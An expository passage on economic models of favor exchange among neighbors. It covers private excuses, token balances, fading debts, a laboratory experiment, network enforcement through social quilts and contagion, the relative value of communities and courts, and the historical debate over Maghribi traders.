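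People might respond by keeping fewer partners. If a search took about 60 periods, they could keep at most seven, and those with seven would again have no room for another. The partner limit and the time needed to find a replacement would depend on each other. But a custom of keeping fewer partners than people can sustain would not keep cheaters out, because any two people would gain by making an exception for each other, just as new partners gain by skipping a slow start.

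Someone who cheats repeatedly faces a further obstacle to replacing lost partners. If Alice loses six of her nine partners, she has three left, like Frank, and would call on any new partner often. In the example, anyone who already has seven partners would turn her away if they could see how few she had, even if they didn't know what she had done. They would also turn away a newcomer to the neighborhood, or someone whose friends had all moved away.

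## When a refusal may be an honest inability to help

So far we have assumed that Ruth can see whether Tom was free when he turned her down, but often she can't. When he tells her he has to work on Tuesday, he may be telling the truth, or he may prefer a quiet evening at home. If she accepts every excuse, he loses nothing by making one up, so he will always say he is busy. A court cannot help unless it can find out whether he was free.

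Suppose Ruth instead drops Tom the first time he fails to help, and he does the same to her. In the main example (v = 7, c = 1, α = 0.15, p = 0.25, δ = 0.99), with no other partners, each is free only a quarter of the time. Three requests in four fail because the person asked isn't free, and the link lasts about four weeks on average. Its future value to Tom falls from 22.3 to 0.96, which is less than what he loses by doing a favor (c = 1), so he would refuse her even when he was free.

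They could be more lenient by ending the link after only some failures, chosen at random. The link would then last longer, but Tom would also risk less by inventing an excuse. In this example, no degree of leniency gets him to help.

### Keeping a balance

Ruth and Tom can avoid judging excuses by counting favors. The economist Markus Möbius introduced this approach in *Trading Favors* (2001), a model of two people in which only the person able to do a favor knows that the chance has come up. Theorists usually describe the count in terms of tokens, or chips, which may exist only in the two people's heads. Each person starts with the same number. Whoever receives a favor hands over a token, and someone who has run out may not ask again until they earn one by doing a favor. The starting number therefore limits how many favors anyone can owe.

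If Tom says he is busy, the balance doesn't change, and Ruth doesn't have to decide whether to believe him. But if he was free, he has passed up a token. He will help whenever he can if he values a token at least as much as the time and effort the favor takes.

In the simplest version, there is only one token, so the two people take turns. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, work out how patient people must be for this to last. In the notation used here, their condition is c ≤ δr(v − c)/(1 − δ), which is the pair inequality with no outside penalty. So any pair patient enough to exchange favors when each can see whether the other is free is also patient enough to take turns when neither can see this. But they lose half the favors, because half the time the person who needs help already owes a favor.

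With more tokens they lose fewer favors. If each starts with one, there are three balances: they are even, Ruth owes a favor, or Tom does. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, show that over time such a pair spends an equal share of periods at each balance, so Ruth is at her cap a third of the time. Then she can't ask Tom for anything, even when he is free and the favor would be worth 7 to her and cost him 1. She has to wait for a chance to repay him, which takes 27 weeks on average. With a cap of two there are five balances, and she is at her cap a fifth of the time.

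The table applies this to the main example. The last column shows how much doing a favor adds to the giver's continuation value when the reward is smallest. This increase must be at least 1, the cost of a favor.

| Arrangement | Worthwhile favors lost in the long run | Value to each person at the start | Smallest reward for a favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50% | 11.3 (average of the two) | 3.53 |
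| Cap of one | 33% | 15.6 | 2.23 |
| Cap of two | 20% | 19.0 | 1.17 |
| Cap of three | fails | fails | 0.80 |
| Ability visible to both | 0% | 22.5 | 22.28 |

This pair can sustain a cap of at most two. An extra token makes a difference to Tom only once he runs out of tokens or holds all of them. If he runs out, it gets him one more favor, worth 7. If he comes to hold them all, it spares him from doing one more favor, which would have reduced his payoff by 1. A higher cap delays both events, so Tom discounts them more heavily.

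Tom's reward for doing Ruth a favor also depends on the current balance of favors. With a cap of two, the favor is worth 4.23 to him if he owes her two, 2.59 if he owes her one, 1.66 if they are even and 1.17 if she already owes him one. The favor that takes Ruth to the cap is therefore the hardest for her to get. If the cap were three, the favor that took her to it would be worth only 0.80 to Tom, so he would claim to be busy.

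The earlier pair with v = 3 and δ = 0.95 cannot sustain even a cap of one. When neither owes the other a favor, doing one would add only 0.61 to the giver's continuation value, so they can only take turns. If the pair in the main example had a discount factor of 0.999, they could use a cap of seven and would lose only one worthwhile favor in fifteen. Olszewski and Safronov prove that as δ approaches 1, people can use ever higher caps and the loss shrinks toward zero.

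Olszewski and Safronov's proof covers two people in symmetric positions, each in one of two conditions, such as free or busy. Suppose Tom can also be free but exhausted. Ideally, he would then help only if Ruth's need were great or he owed her a lot. With this third condition, trading one token for one favor may not be fully efficient, however patient they are. If one of them is free more often than the other, Olszewski and Safronov find that a favor must sometimes earn only a chance of a token.

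Accounts of Möbius's model differ on what happens when someone reaches the cap on favors owed. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell say that person gets no help until they repay, as in the calculations above. Olszewski and Safronov say cooperation breaks down once someone has issued a certain number of tokens, which makes Möbius's model less efficient than their own.

### Debts that fade

Under the rules so far, one favor always repays one favor, and a debt stays the same until someone repays it. *Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) relaxes both rules. In its model, chances to do favors again arrive at random and in private. Under the best arrangements, the more Ruth already owes Tom, the less a further favor from him adds to her debt. Debts also shrink during periods when neither does the other a favor, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness. They find that the two changes together allow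 considerably higher payoffs than one-for-one tokens.

Forgiveness is generous to Ruth, but it also gives Tom a reason to keep helping her. Under a plain cap, he stops once she owes him the maximum, because he has nothing more to gain. If her debt fades whenever nothing happens, he can keep it from fading by doing her another favor, perhaps a small one.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell study this in a model where favors can be any size. In each period, one of two people may receive a dollar, and nobody else sees whether they did. That person can send any part of it to the other. The amount sent grows on average but is sometimes lost, and only the receiver learns whether it was lost. So the second person can't tell whether the first had anything to give, and the first can't tell whether the second has anything to give back.

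Their main solution avoids the second problem by crediting the sender for what they sent, regardless of the outcome. If Ruth lends Tom money for a market stall and tells no one what she expects, he owes her a favor whether the stall makes money or fails, so he never has to prove that it failed. The favor he owes then shrinks with every quiet period.

We can apply Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's formulas to the main example, where a dollar is worth 7 on average to the person who receives it. Suppose Ruth has just received a favor from Tom. If she gets the next dollar, she should send him all of it, but if he gets it, he should send her only 10 cents. After one quiet week, Ruth should send 92 cents and Tom 18, and after four, Ruth should send 76 and Tom 34. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell imagine the person in debt, here Ruth, asking what the other has done for them lately.

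The improvement is modest in this example. When δ is between about 0.82 and 0.95, people can sustain only one token, and taking turns gives them half of the possible gains from exchange. Fading debts raise this to at most 54 percent. When δ is 0.99, fading debts give 55 percent, while the plain balance with a cap of two gives 84 percent. Fading debts can do worse because Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell consider only arrangements in which the two people's expected payoffs always add up to the same total, which excludes a balance with several tokens. Their claim covers only the middle range, where a single token is the best a token system can do.

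A cap also gives partners a reason to renegotiate. When Ruth has reached hers and needs a sitter on an evening when Tom is free, both might like to let her owe one more favor, but if they always did, there would be no cap. Hauser and Hopenhayn show that their best arrangements are renegotiation-proof, meaning that no such exception would be welcome to both partners. This result depends on time being continuous. In the version with separate periods, Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell find that the best arrangements are not renegotiation-proof if the receiver cannot return anything immediately.

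Making favors small enough can also allow some exchange, however impatient people are. Kalla (2010) shows this with a model in *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions*, which drops the assumption that a favor's benefit exceeds the giver's loss by a fixed ratio. In the model, a dollar means more to someone who has nothing than to someone who already has a dollar, so people trade favors as a kind of insurance. Giving up the first few cents hurts the giver very little and helps the other person a lot.

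Kalla compares two arrangements at a discount factor of 0.78, which is just high enough for people to take turns doing half-dollar favors. In the first, they take turns and get half of the gains that full sharing would bring. In the second, they start even, the first favor is 22 cents, and the person who owes it gives back 28 cents to make them even again, which gets them 63 percent of those gains. If favors had a fixed size and value, people just patient enough to take turns could not have sustained the extra balance.

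### Making both people pay for a failure

Balances reward one person at the other's expense. The alternative is to punish both when something looks wrong, as Ruth and Tom did at the start of this section by ending the link after a failed request. That didn't work because honest failures were so common. If honest failures were rare, punishing both could work better than a balance.

Suppose Ruth and Tom are each free 90 percent of the time and the other values stay the same. They agree that each failed request has a 1.3 percent chance of ending the link, which is just enough to make honesty worthwhile. This gives them 96 percent of what they would get if both could see who was free. If they use a balance instead, the highest workable cap is now four, which gives them 91 percent. A balance wastes favors however honest and available people are, whereas joint punishment wastes value only when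 someone really is busy.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell reach the same conclusion for their trust game, which allows two innocent explanations: neither person had anything to give, or the money sent did not grow. If the first is rare, patient people can come close to the full gains from exchange by punishing both people whenever nobody gives. If the second is rare, they can do so by punishing both people whenever no money comes back. If both explanations are common, joint punishment cannot sustain any cooperation, but a balance still can.

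Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also combine the two approaches, beginning with what they call a honeymoon. Nobody owes anything at the start, so both people can promise to send everything they receive. If one of them does, they go on to exchange favors with fading debts. If neither does, both are punished, and the relationship may end there. This is the opposite of the slow beginnings in Ghosh and Ray's model. A honeymoon is worthwhile only if each person's chance of being able to help in a given period exceeds 1/(v + 1), taking c as 1. With v = 7, that threshold is one in eight, well above Ruth and Tom's 0.0375.

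In all of these models, each person knows that the other is patient enough to cooperate and doubts only whether they were able to help. *Essays in Favor-Trading*, a dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, adds doubt about willingness, because some people discount the future so heavily that they will never return a favor, and nobody can identify them at first. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, who discuss Kalla's work on this problem, patient people can recognize each other by exchanging favors under some conditions, but in symmetric equilibria they must do so within a limited time. After that, their beliefs about each other differ too much. An honest person who is busy for the first few months may therefore lose the relationship permanently.

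### What people did in a laboratory

Degan, Li and Xie (2025), in *Favor exchange with private costs*, studied how people handle this problem when real money is at stake. In their experiment, a favor was always worth 10 points to the receiver. It cost the giver 1 point with a probability of 45 percent and otherwise 11 or 15, depending on the session. People saw only their own cost, and the two members of a pair never both had a low cost in the same round. Someone with a high cost is in much the same position as Tom when he has to work, because the favor would cost them more than it is worth to the receiver.

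The November 2024 working paper describes sessions with 194 people in Canada, most of them undergraduates. Each was paired with an anonymous partner, and both decided at the same time whether to do a favor. After every round, there was an 85 percent chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, everyone got a new partner. In half of the sessions, the screen also showed the running balance of favors in large colored type. In the other half, participants could work it out from a list of past rounds.

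The table gives results for each of the four treatments. The first two rows are averages over sessions. The other rows are estimates of the share of behavior each strategy accounts for, based on the last five games of each session.

| | Cost 15, no balance shown | Cost 11, no balance shown | Cost 15, balance shown | Cost 11, balance shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap favors done | 51% | 48% | 54% | 62% |
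| Expensive favors done | 11% | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| Never help | 46% | 52% | 44% | 19% |
| Help whenever it is cheap | 27% | 15% | 24% | 42% |
| Keep a balance with a cap of one or two | 12% | 29% | 25% | 39% |

Degan and colleagues report that pairs reached 63 percent efficiency on average, which they consider high given how easy it was to hide a low cost. But their scale makes the figure look better than it is. A score of zero means that people did only the expensive favors, so a pair that never did any favors would still score about 12 percent when the high cost was 11, and about 40 percent when it was 15. If never helping counts as zero instead, the averages in the table imply that people obtained roughly half of the possible gains.

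The second most common strategy overall was to help whenever the cost was low. It would be ideal if everyone followed it, but it is not an equilibrium, because anyone paired with such a person would gain by always claiming a high cost. Some people who seemed to follow it may have been keeping a balance with a high cap that they never reached. The estimates cannot distinguish the two strategies, so the last row of the table may understate how many people kept count.

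There is also more direct evidence that people keep count of favors, although the effect is small. A low cost raised the chance of a favor by 33 to 45 percentage points, but the increase was 5 to 9 points smaller among people who had already given more than they had received.

Participants were selective about what should happen when one person owed another the maximum number of favors. One rule excuses the person who is owed from doing more favors. Another makes the person who owes do a favor in the next round, whatever it costs. When the high cost was 11, the second rule was an equilibrium and yielded more points per round (3.98 against 3.48, with a cap of two), because a favor that costs 11 and is worth 10 loses only 1 point, while skipping a low-cost favor loses 9. Yet the estimates showed no significant use of it. Degan and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to give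 a generous partner a rest than to force a debtor into a very costly favor.

Showing the balance of favors raised the share of people who kept a balance by 11 or 12 percentage points. It had no statistically significant effect on how often individuals did favors, and it improved efficiency significantly only when the high cost was 11. Reminding people who owes whom may therefore change how they cooperate more reliably than how much they cooperate.

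### Excuses among several partners

Now suppose Alice has nine partners who can all babysit. When Bob says he is busy, she asks Carol, and then the others in turn, until someone agrees. If Bob was lying, she still finds a sitter 90 percent of the time, so the lie does her little harm. Most of the burden falls on the partner who takes his place, and that partner cannot know that Bob should have gone.

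Alice will also take longer to notice. An honest partner who is free a quarter of the time has only about a 4 percent chance of turning down eleven requests in a row, so she might reasonably become suspicious after eleven refusals. If Bob were her only partner, she would ask him about once every seven weeks and get eleven refusals in about a year and a half. With nine partners, asked in random order, she asks Bob about once every 16 weeks, so eleven refusals take more than three years. If he sometimes helped, she would take far longer to become suspicious.

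Çelebi avoids these problems by assuming that ability to help is visible. He writes that if it were hidden, each additional partner would still be worth less than the one before, but he does not work out how people would punish failures to help or how many partners they could keep.

Balances are an obvious candidate, but with several partners they affect one another. In Çelebi's model, Alice picks at random among the partners who are free, because it makes no difference to her whom she asks. If asking Bob uses up a token, she will probably turn first to whoever owes her the most. How soon Bob can expect a request from her then depends on her balances with eight other people. Bob cannot see these balances under bilateral enforcement, although they determine what a token from her is worth to him.

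Suppose everyone has nine partners, as in the main example, and every link except the one between Alice and Bob works as if ability were visible. A rough calculation suggests that Alice and Bob can then just manage to take turns, but that even a cap of one would fail, because each could usually get the same help elsewhere.

If everyone took turns with every partner, however, Alice could ask each of them only about half of the time. This would be as if her partners were free less often, which in the main example lets people keep more partners. Hidden ability could therefore raise the partner limit while reducing the help people got from each partner. This is only an inference from the example, and a full answer would require determining the balances and the number of partners together.

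None of the models in this section does that. The models of Möbius, Hauser and Hopenhayn, Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, and Kalla all have two people. Olszewski and Safronov mention a more complicated token system that works for some games with more than two, but it comes close to full efficiency only as people become almost perfectly patient. *A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) does let the cost of a favor vary at random in a whole network. Its community expects people to help whenever the cost is below some threshold, and it excludes anyone who doesn't or who refuses to take part in the exclusion. But a community can apply this rule only if people can tell what the favor would have cost, and the penalty then comes from the community rather than from one partner alone.

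## What punishment by third parties adds, and what it displaces

If Tom refuses to babysit for Ruth, the other neighbors may stop helping him too, so he would lose several links instead of one. Whether this gives him more reason to agree depends on how many favors he can refuse before the others respond.

### Why it matters that favors come one at a time

Suppose Tom has five partners who each need a favor from him every day. If all five will drop him after a single refusal, he has no reason to refuse only one. He can refuse all five on the same day, which spares him five favors but loses him five links. This is worthwhile exactly when refusing one partner and losing one link is worthwhile, so the threat of joint punishment doesn't change whether he cooperates.

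Bendor and Mookherjee (1990) studied a model of this kind in *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation*. According to Çelebi, they showed that third-party punishment cannot improve on bilateral enforcement if payoffs are separable and symmetric. Payoffs are separable if what a person gets from one partner doesn't depend on their dealings with the others.

Punishment by third parties can sustain more favors when some links are stronger than others. Suppose a favor costs 1, and Tom's links with Ruth and Carol are worth 1.4 and 0.8 to him. Under bilateral enforcement, he helps Ruth and refuses Carol. If both women would drop him for refusing either of them, refusing both would save him 2 but lose him links worth 2.2, so he helps both. *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* (Ali and Miller, 2013) describes a 2011 model by Lippert and Spagnolo that works this way. In that model, all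 partners meet at the same time, and links worth more than a favor costs support links worth less.

In the favor game, at most one person asks for help in a period, so Tom can save only c, by refusing one favor, before the neighbors hear what he has done. If c is 1, he has five links worth 0.3 each, and news spreads immediately, then refusing Ruth saves him 1 but loses him all five links, worth 1.5 in total. Long gaps between favors make each link worth less, but they also prevent him from cheating everyone at once.

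### How many links must be at risk

Jackson and colleagues study fixed-rate favors between pairs that cannot keep up the exchange alone. Granting a favor is worthwhile only if a person would lose at least m links by refusing, where m is the smallest whole number for which m times the value of a link is at least c. In the earlier example with v = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.95, a link is worth 0.71 if the contact rate is 0.01875, so m is 2. In the group of 100 specialists, a link is worth 0.22, so m is 5.

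One way to put enough links at risk is to threaten that everyone will stop helping everyone else after any refusal. With this threat, favor exchange could last in any network where each person has at least m partners. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium because nobody gains by helping once everyone else has stopped. But people who had nothing to do with the refusal would have to give up links that still benefit them, so they would have good reason to agree to keep helping each other.

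Jackson and colleagues therefore ask which links would survive a refusal. The refused link ends permanently, and the people involved move to a smaller network that can itself last. They never settle for one network if another lasting network made of the remaining links would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Whoever refused must still lose at least m links.

An example with four people shows how much this rules out. Let m be 2, and suppose that every pair among Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan exchanges favors except Ann and Dan. Everyone has at least two partners, so the threat to end all exchange would sustain all five links. If Ben refuses Cleo a favor and their link ends, the four remaining links form a ring in which Ann and Dan each exchange favors with both Ben and Cleo.

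This ring can last because anyone who refuses a favor loses both their links, worth 1.43 in total, which is more than they gain by refusing. The refusal breaks one link and leaves the other three in a row. The people at the ends of the row have only one partner each and so too little to lose. They refuse the next request, and the row falls apart.

But the original network cannot last, because the ring can continue without the link between Ben and Cleo. If Ben refuses Cleo, all four would rather continue with the ring than stop altogether. Ben expects this, so he expects to lose only the link with Cleo, worth 0.71, and he refuses her. The additional link therefore makes the group less able to punish Ben.

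A different weakness of the ring is that losses spread. If Ann refuses Ben, Dan ends up with no partners, although he has never exchanged favors with Ann. Jackson and colleagues call this social contagion. They define a network as robust if a refusal can destroy links only among the person who refused and that person's partners, and if this remains true in any lasting network that earlier losses could leave.

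The robust networks consist of small cliques, groups in which everyone exchanges favors with everyone else. Each clique has m + 1 members, so each member has m partners. If one member refuses another, both are left with m − 1 links in the clique, and the other members can no longer trust them. The clique then falls apart, and the person who refused loses exactly m links. Other cliques survive because their members still have enough to lose.

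Two cliques can share one member, but the cliques must connect like the branches of a tree. If they formed a long loop, the links along it could survive as a ring, and one refusal could then spread all the way around. Jackson and colleagues call these networks social quilts. They consist of triangles when m is 2, and of cliques of six in the group of 100 specialists.

In a social quilt with m of at least 2, every link is supported, meaning the two people it connects have a partner in common. Researchers can look for this pattern in data on villages. But the theory doesn't limit how many partners a person can have. With fixed-rate favors, Ann can belong to two cliques or twenty, because each clique enforces its own favors.

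### When news has to travel

Jackson and colleagues assume that everyone learns of a refusal immediately, whereas in Ali and Miller's model people see only their own dealings. Two partners meet at random times, choose how much is at stake, and play a prisoner's dilemma. Higher stakes increase the gains from cooperation, but the temptation to cheat grows even faster. The highest stakes at which people still cooperate therefore measure how strong enforcement is.

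Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are all partners, and let k be the discounted number of future meetings that each pair expects. In one example, Ali and Miller find that a pair can cooperate at stakes of up to k under bilateral enforcement. If everyone saw every meeting, Alice would lose two partners by cheating one, and the highest stakes would double to 2k. If Carol can learn that Alice cheated only by dealing with Bob, the highest stakes are

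k(1 + 4k)/(1 + 3k).

This is more than k but never more than a third above it, however patient people are. Once Alice has cheated Bob, she will also cheat Carol if she meets Carol before Bob does. Alice and Bob are equally likely to meet Carol first, so Alice has an even chance of cheating twice. Greater patience makes future cooperation more valuable but doesn't help Bob reach Carol first.

In this arrangement, Bob passes on the news by cheating Carol, although she has done nothing wrong. He has reason to do so because he no longer expects anything from Alice, and the stakes are too high for him and Carol to sustain alone. Carol then draws the same conclusion and cheats both Alice and Bob.

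The news must also be able to reach Alice's other partners. If Bob and Carol don't know each other, Alice loses nothing with Carol by cheating Bob, and the highest stakes are the same as under bilateral enforcement. If people form a circle in which each deals only with two neighbors, the news has to travel all the way around. In Ali and Miller's formula, the highest stakes for very patient people are 33 percent above the bilateral level in a circle of three, 14 percent in a circle of four and 7 percent in a circle of five. The advantage disappears in a very large circle.

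Ali and Miller prove that if nobody can have more than d partners, people do best in separate cliques of d + 1. The proof covers only arrangements in which conduct stays the same over time as long as nobody cheats. In a clique, Bob deals directly with all of Alice's other partners, so if she cheats him, the news reaches them at least as fast as it would in any other network with the same maximum number of partners.

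Both theories therefore favor cliques, but for different reasons. In social quilts, cliques are small so that breaking one link will break the rest, which makes the punishment credible. In Ali and Miller's model, cliques spread news quickly, and larger ones do better. If links take no effort to maintain, or if each takes the same effort, then in the best network everybody deals with everybody else. Cliques stay small only if each additional link takes more effort to maintain than the one before.

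### Whether a group can keep up a punishment

Renegotiation keeps the cliques in a social quilt small, since people will not carry out a punishment that all of them would rather cancel. But in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) find that renegotiation need not weaken group punishment at all if everyone can see what everyone does. They take a kind of punishment that survives renegotiation between two people and extend it to a whole group. Anyone who cheats must work for the next partner they meet while that partner does nothing in return, and the others continue to cooperate among themselves.

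Ali and colleagues give two reasons why their conclusion differs from that of Jackson and colleagues. They let a cheat make up with the victim, whereas Jackson and colleagues end that link permanently. They also let people vary how much they do for one another, whereas in the favor game every favor is the same size.

The favor game suggests that the permanent loss of the link matters more. In the earlier example of four people with five links, Ben would refuse Cleo. Suppose instead that anyone who refuses a favor keeps all their links but gets no help from anybody until they have done one favor. If another person refuses in the meantime, the newer debt replaces the older one. As with the single pair that repaid a refusal with one favor, refusing only postpones the choice. Each person will grant favors if all their links together are worth at least c, and here everyone has at least two links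 worth 0.71 each.

As with the single pair, the debt hurts the person who owes a favor and benefits their partners. The arrangement is therefore weakly renegotiation-proof, and all five links can last even though every favor is the same size. This calculation extends Ali and colleagues' idea and does not appear in their paper.

If everyone can see who owes a favor, people need enough partners, but those partners need not know one another. Common partners matter again when news travels only through the network, because everyone who meets Ben must know that he owes a favor, and someone he has never refused can learn this only from others.

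When conduct is private, Ali and colleagues let each pair secretly switch to any arrangement that both know would make them better off. After someone cheats, the bad news spreads by contagion as before, but any two people who both know about it can return to the level of cooperation they could sustain alone. This weakens the punishment, so the highest stakes at which people can cooperate are slightly lower than without renegotiation. As the community grows, however, the proportional loss shrinks toward zero, because the number of people who will punish a cheat grows faster than each one's punishment weakens.

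Contagion still makes innocent people stop cooperating with one another for a time. Miller and Tan (2026), in *Seeking Relationship Support*, avoid this with an arrangement they call restitution. It allows high cooperation on every supported link and preserves it between innocent people after someone cheats. People need to know only their own neighborhood of the network. If restitution works as well in practice, a link needs just one common partner to benefit from third parties, and people gain little from forming complete cliques.

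### Why a member may refuse outsiders

All these models assume that the value of a link doesn't depend on how many other partners a person has. But when favors are substitutable, a community that gives its members more partners also makes each partner easier to replace. Çelebi studies how this affects members' dealings with people outside the community.

In his model, each person belongs to one community, which may have only one member. Members know how other members have treated one another and can punish them for it. Enforcement between people from different communities is bilateral.

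In the main example (v = 7, c = 1, α = 0.15, p = 0.25, δ = 0.99 and γ = 0), bilateral enforcement allows at most nine partners. Suppose Alice belongs to a community of 16 who all help one another and all drop anyone who refuses to help a member or drops one. Her 15 partners are together worth about 88 to her, so she will not risk losing them to avoid a favor that costs 1.

Now Bob, an outsider with three partners, proposes to exchange favors with Alice. The link would be worth 10.0 to him. Alice would then have 16 partners, and Bob would rarely be the only one free to help, so his future help would be worth only 0.35 to her, even if he never asked for anything again. When he first asks for a favor, she loses less by refusing than by helping, and none of her other partners will punish her for it.

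Proposition 8 generalizes this. If two people from different communities exchange favors, neither can have more than B* partners, because their link has to survive under bilateral enforcement and whichever of them has more partners faces the same comparison that determined B*. So anyone who uses a community to keep more than B* partners can have partners only inside that community.

The result depends on substitutability. If favors are fixed-rate, Bob's help is worth as much to Alice when she has 15 other partners as when she has none, so she will exchange favors with him if their link passes the pair inequality, whatever her community does. If all links are also alike, communities matter little to outsiders, because either every pair can sustain exchange without a community or no outsider can get help from anyone. But if links differ, Alice could rely on her community to enforce favors with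 people she seldom deals with and still exchange favors with an outsider she deals with often.

Çelebi also concludes that a community with no more than B* members cannot improve cooperation. This goes further than the proposition, which shows only that members of such a community cannot have more than B* partners. The community can still improve cooperation by sustaining links that would otherwise fail.

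In the earlier example, Helen has seven partners and Frank has three. Their link would be worth 0.93 to Helen, slightly less than the cost of a favor, so she would refuse him. But if one of Helen's partners, Iris, forms a community of three with them and will drop Helen for refusing Frank, Helen would lose 3.72 by refusing, so she helps him. She then has eight partners and he has four, both below the limit of nine, but bilateral enforcement could not sustain their exchange of favors.

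Another assumption is that a community ignores how its members treat outsiders. If Alice's community expelled members who cheated people like Bob, he could trust her. However, its members would have little reason to adopt such a rule, because most outsiders would be a burden to a member who already has 15 partners. If Bob had nine partners including Alice, his future help would still be worth 0.35 to her, less than the 1.53 she would lose by helping him in return.

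Alice turns Bob away only because she already has enough help, and she could also turn him away if paid sitters were cheap. Other communities treat outsiders differently on principle. In *Communitarian versus Universalistic Norms*, Bendor and Mookherjee (2008) compare norms based on people's identity with norms based on their conduct. They find that conduct-based norms stabilize cooperation better in a broad class of circumstances, and that identity-based norms hurt minorities the most. Çelebi's model suggests that outsiders can lose out even if no member has anything against them.

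### What communities and courts are worth

A community can enforce favors only if its members keep track of one another. Çelebi assumes that each member pays an amount κ per period for every other member, and that everyone in the community exchanges favors with everyone else. A member with n partners then gets

α(v − c)(1 − (1 − p)^n) − nκ

per period. Under legal enforcement, people keep their bilateral ties and each pays an amount C(γ) per period for a court that imposes the outside penalty γ. Under purely bilateral enforcement, they pay nothing and have B* partners.

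The table applies these formulas to the main example. The last column shows the most each person would give up per period to have the arrangement instead of purely bilateral enforcement.

| Arrangement | Partners | Payoff before paying for enforcement | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral only | 9 | 0.832 | – |
| Court with a penalty of at least 0.45 | 10 | 0.849 | 0.017 |
| Court with a penalty of at least 0.83 | 11 | 0.862 | 0.030 |
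| Community of 16 | 15 | 0.888 | 0.056 |

According to Proposition 9, a community does better than bilateral enforcement only if κ, a member's cost per period of keeping track of each other member, is below one threshold, and better than the best court only if κ is below another. In the main example, the first threshold is about 0.0037. If a period is a week, the community does better than bilateral enforcement only if keeping track of each other member costs less than doing one favor every five years.

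The threshold is so low because nine partners already meet 92 percent of a person's needs. A community can add at most the remaining 8 percent, and its members have to keep track of everyone in it, including the nine they could have trusted without it. For the same reason, a community with only slightly more than nine partners is never worthwhile in this example, so as κ falls, people go directly from nine partners without a community to 15 partners within one.

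A community is worth far more to people who cannot sustain bilateral ties. If the discount factor in the example is 0.80 instead of 0.99, even an only partner is worth just 0.90, so nobody helps anybody under bilateral enforcement. But a community of five can keep favors going as long as κ is no more than about 0.09, 25 times the earlier threshold. (This calculation assumes that someone who loses their place in the community also stops paying for it.)

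The value of a court varies in the same way. In Çelebi's second example, where a favor costs 1.5 and is worth 5.3, people can keep no partners without a court but four with a court that imposes a penalty of 1. Each person would pay up to 0.224 per period for that penalty, whereas in the main example any court is worth at most 0.030.

Population size may also matter. If a whole society shares the cost of one court, each person pays less as the population grows, but members of a community get no such saving. In an appendix, Çelebi concludes that courts do better than communities in any sufficiently large society. His proof assumes that a heavy enough penalty can bring people arbitrarily close to always finding help, but in his model no penalty can raise the partner limit above a ceiling, which is 11 in the main example.

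Even a free court therefore cannot raise anyone's payoff above 0.862 in that example. A community of 18 does better than that if κ is below about 0.0018, however large the society is. The appendix also concludes that courts do better than purely bilateral enforcement once the population is large enough. This conclusion fails when people are so patient that they can keep 11 partners without a court, because a penalty then adds nothing.

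### The Maghribi and Genoese traders

Çelebi uses these results to explain a well-known contrast in economic history. Medieval Mediterranean merchants often relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods, and an agent could keep part of the money. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that two groups of traders dealt with this problem differently.

The Maghribis were Jewish traders of the eleventh century. In Greif's account, which Çelebi quotes at length, they wrote to one another with commercial news and gossip, including how agents had behaved. They did important business in public and made the names of witnesses widely known. A common language and religion made it easy to check who belonged to the group. If an agent cheated one of them, the others stopped hiring him.

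The Genoese, who relied on bilateral reputation and courts, did not share information in this way. An agent who cheated a merchant might lose the business of a whole family, if the merchant represented one. Greif sees the courts as a supplement to bilateral reputation, not a replacement, because they could not detect some kinds of cheating, such as false expense reports.

Çelebi describes the Maghribis as a small, close-knit group with a low κ, which made community enforcement suit them. The Genoese lived in a larger, more individualistic society, where keeping track of everyone would have been harder and many people could share the cost of courts.

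Proposition 8 may also explain Greif's observation that Maghribis rarely did business with outsiders. A trader with plenty of agents inside the group had little to lose by cheating a foreigner, so foreigners could not trust him. Greif's own explanation is that Maghribis stood to gain more in the short run by cheating foreigners than by cheating one another. The two explanations are compatible, but only Çelebi's depends on how many agents a trader already had.

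The model fits this trade imperfectly because an agent in Sicily could not sell goods in Egypt, so agents could replace one another only within the same port. If Çelebi's explanation is right, Maghribis should have been most willing to work with outsiders in places where few other Maghribis lived. A trader with only one possible agent in a port would have had a lot to lose by cheating him, whatever the agent's religion or origin.

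Other historians have disputed whether the Maghribi traders formed a closed coalition. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reexamined the evidence and argued that none of Greif's cases showed a coalition punishing a cheat collectively. They found that the traders used legal forms of partnership, took disputes to court and did business with people outside the group. In their view, the Maghribis combined law with reputation much as European merchants did.

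Greif (2012) replied in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* that courts played only a marginal role in relations between merchants and their overseas agents. He argued that many of the legal actions Edwards and Ogilvie cited were unrelated to long-distance trade, and defended his account of collective punishment with individual documents and counts from the surviving letters.

Çelebi relies on Greif's work up to 2006 and doesn't discuss this dispute. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Maghribis were closer to his description of the Genoese, and his theory loses its main historical example of a community that displaced ties with outsiders. If Greif is right, the example still doesn't explain why those ties were rare. To tell the two explanations apart, historians would need to compare traders who had many agents within the group with traders who had few, and see which dealt with outsiders.

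## What villages, firms and experiments show

Historians disagree about what other merchants did after an agent cheated a Maghribi trader. Enforcement is also hard to observe among living people. Researchers can ask who helps whom, but they rarely see anyone refuse a favor, let alone what the neighbors do next, so they mostly have to infer how people enforce favors. They can count partners more easily, but more than one theory can explain why people have few.

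### Favor links in 75 Indian villages

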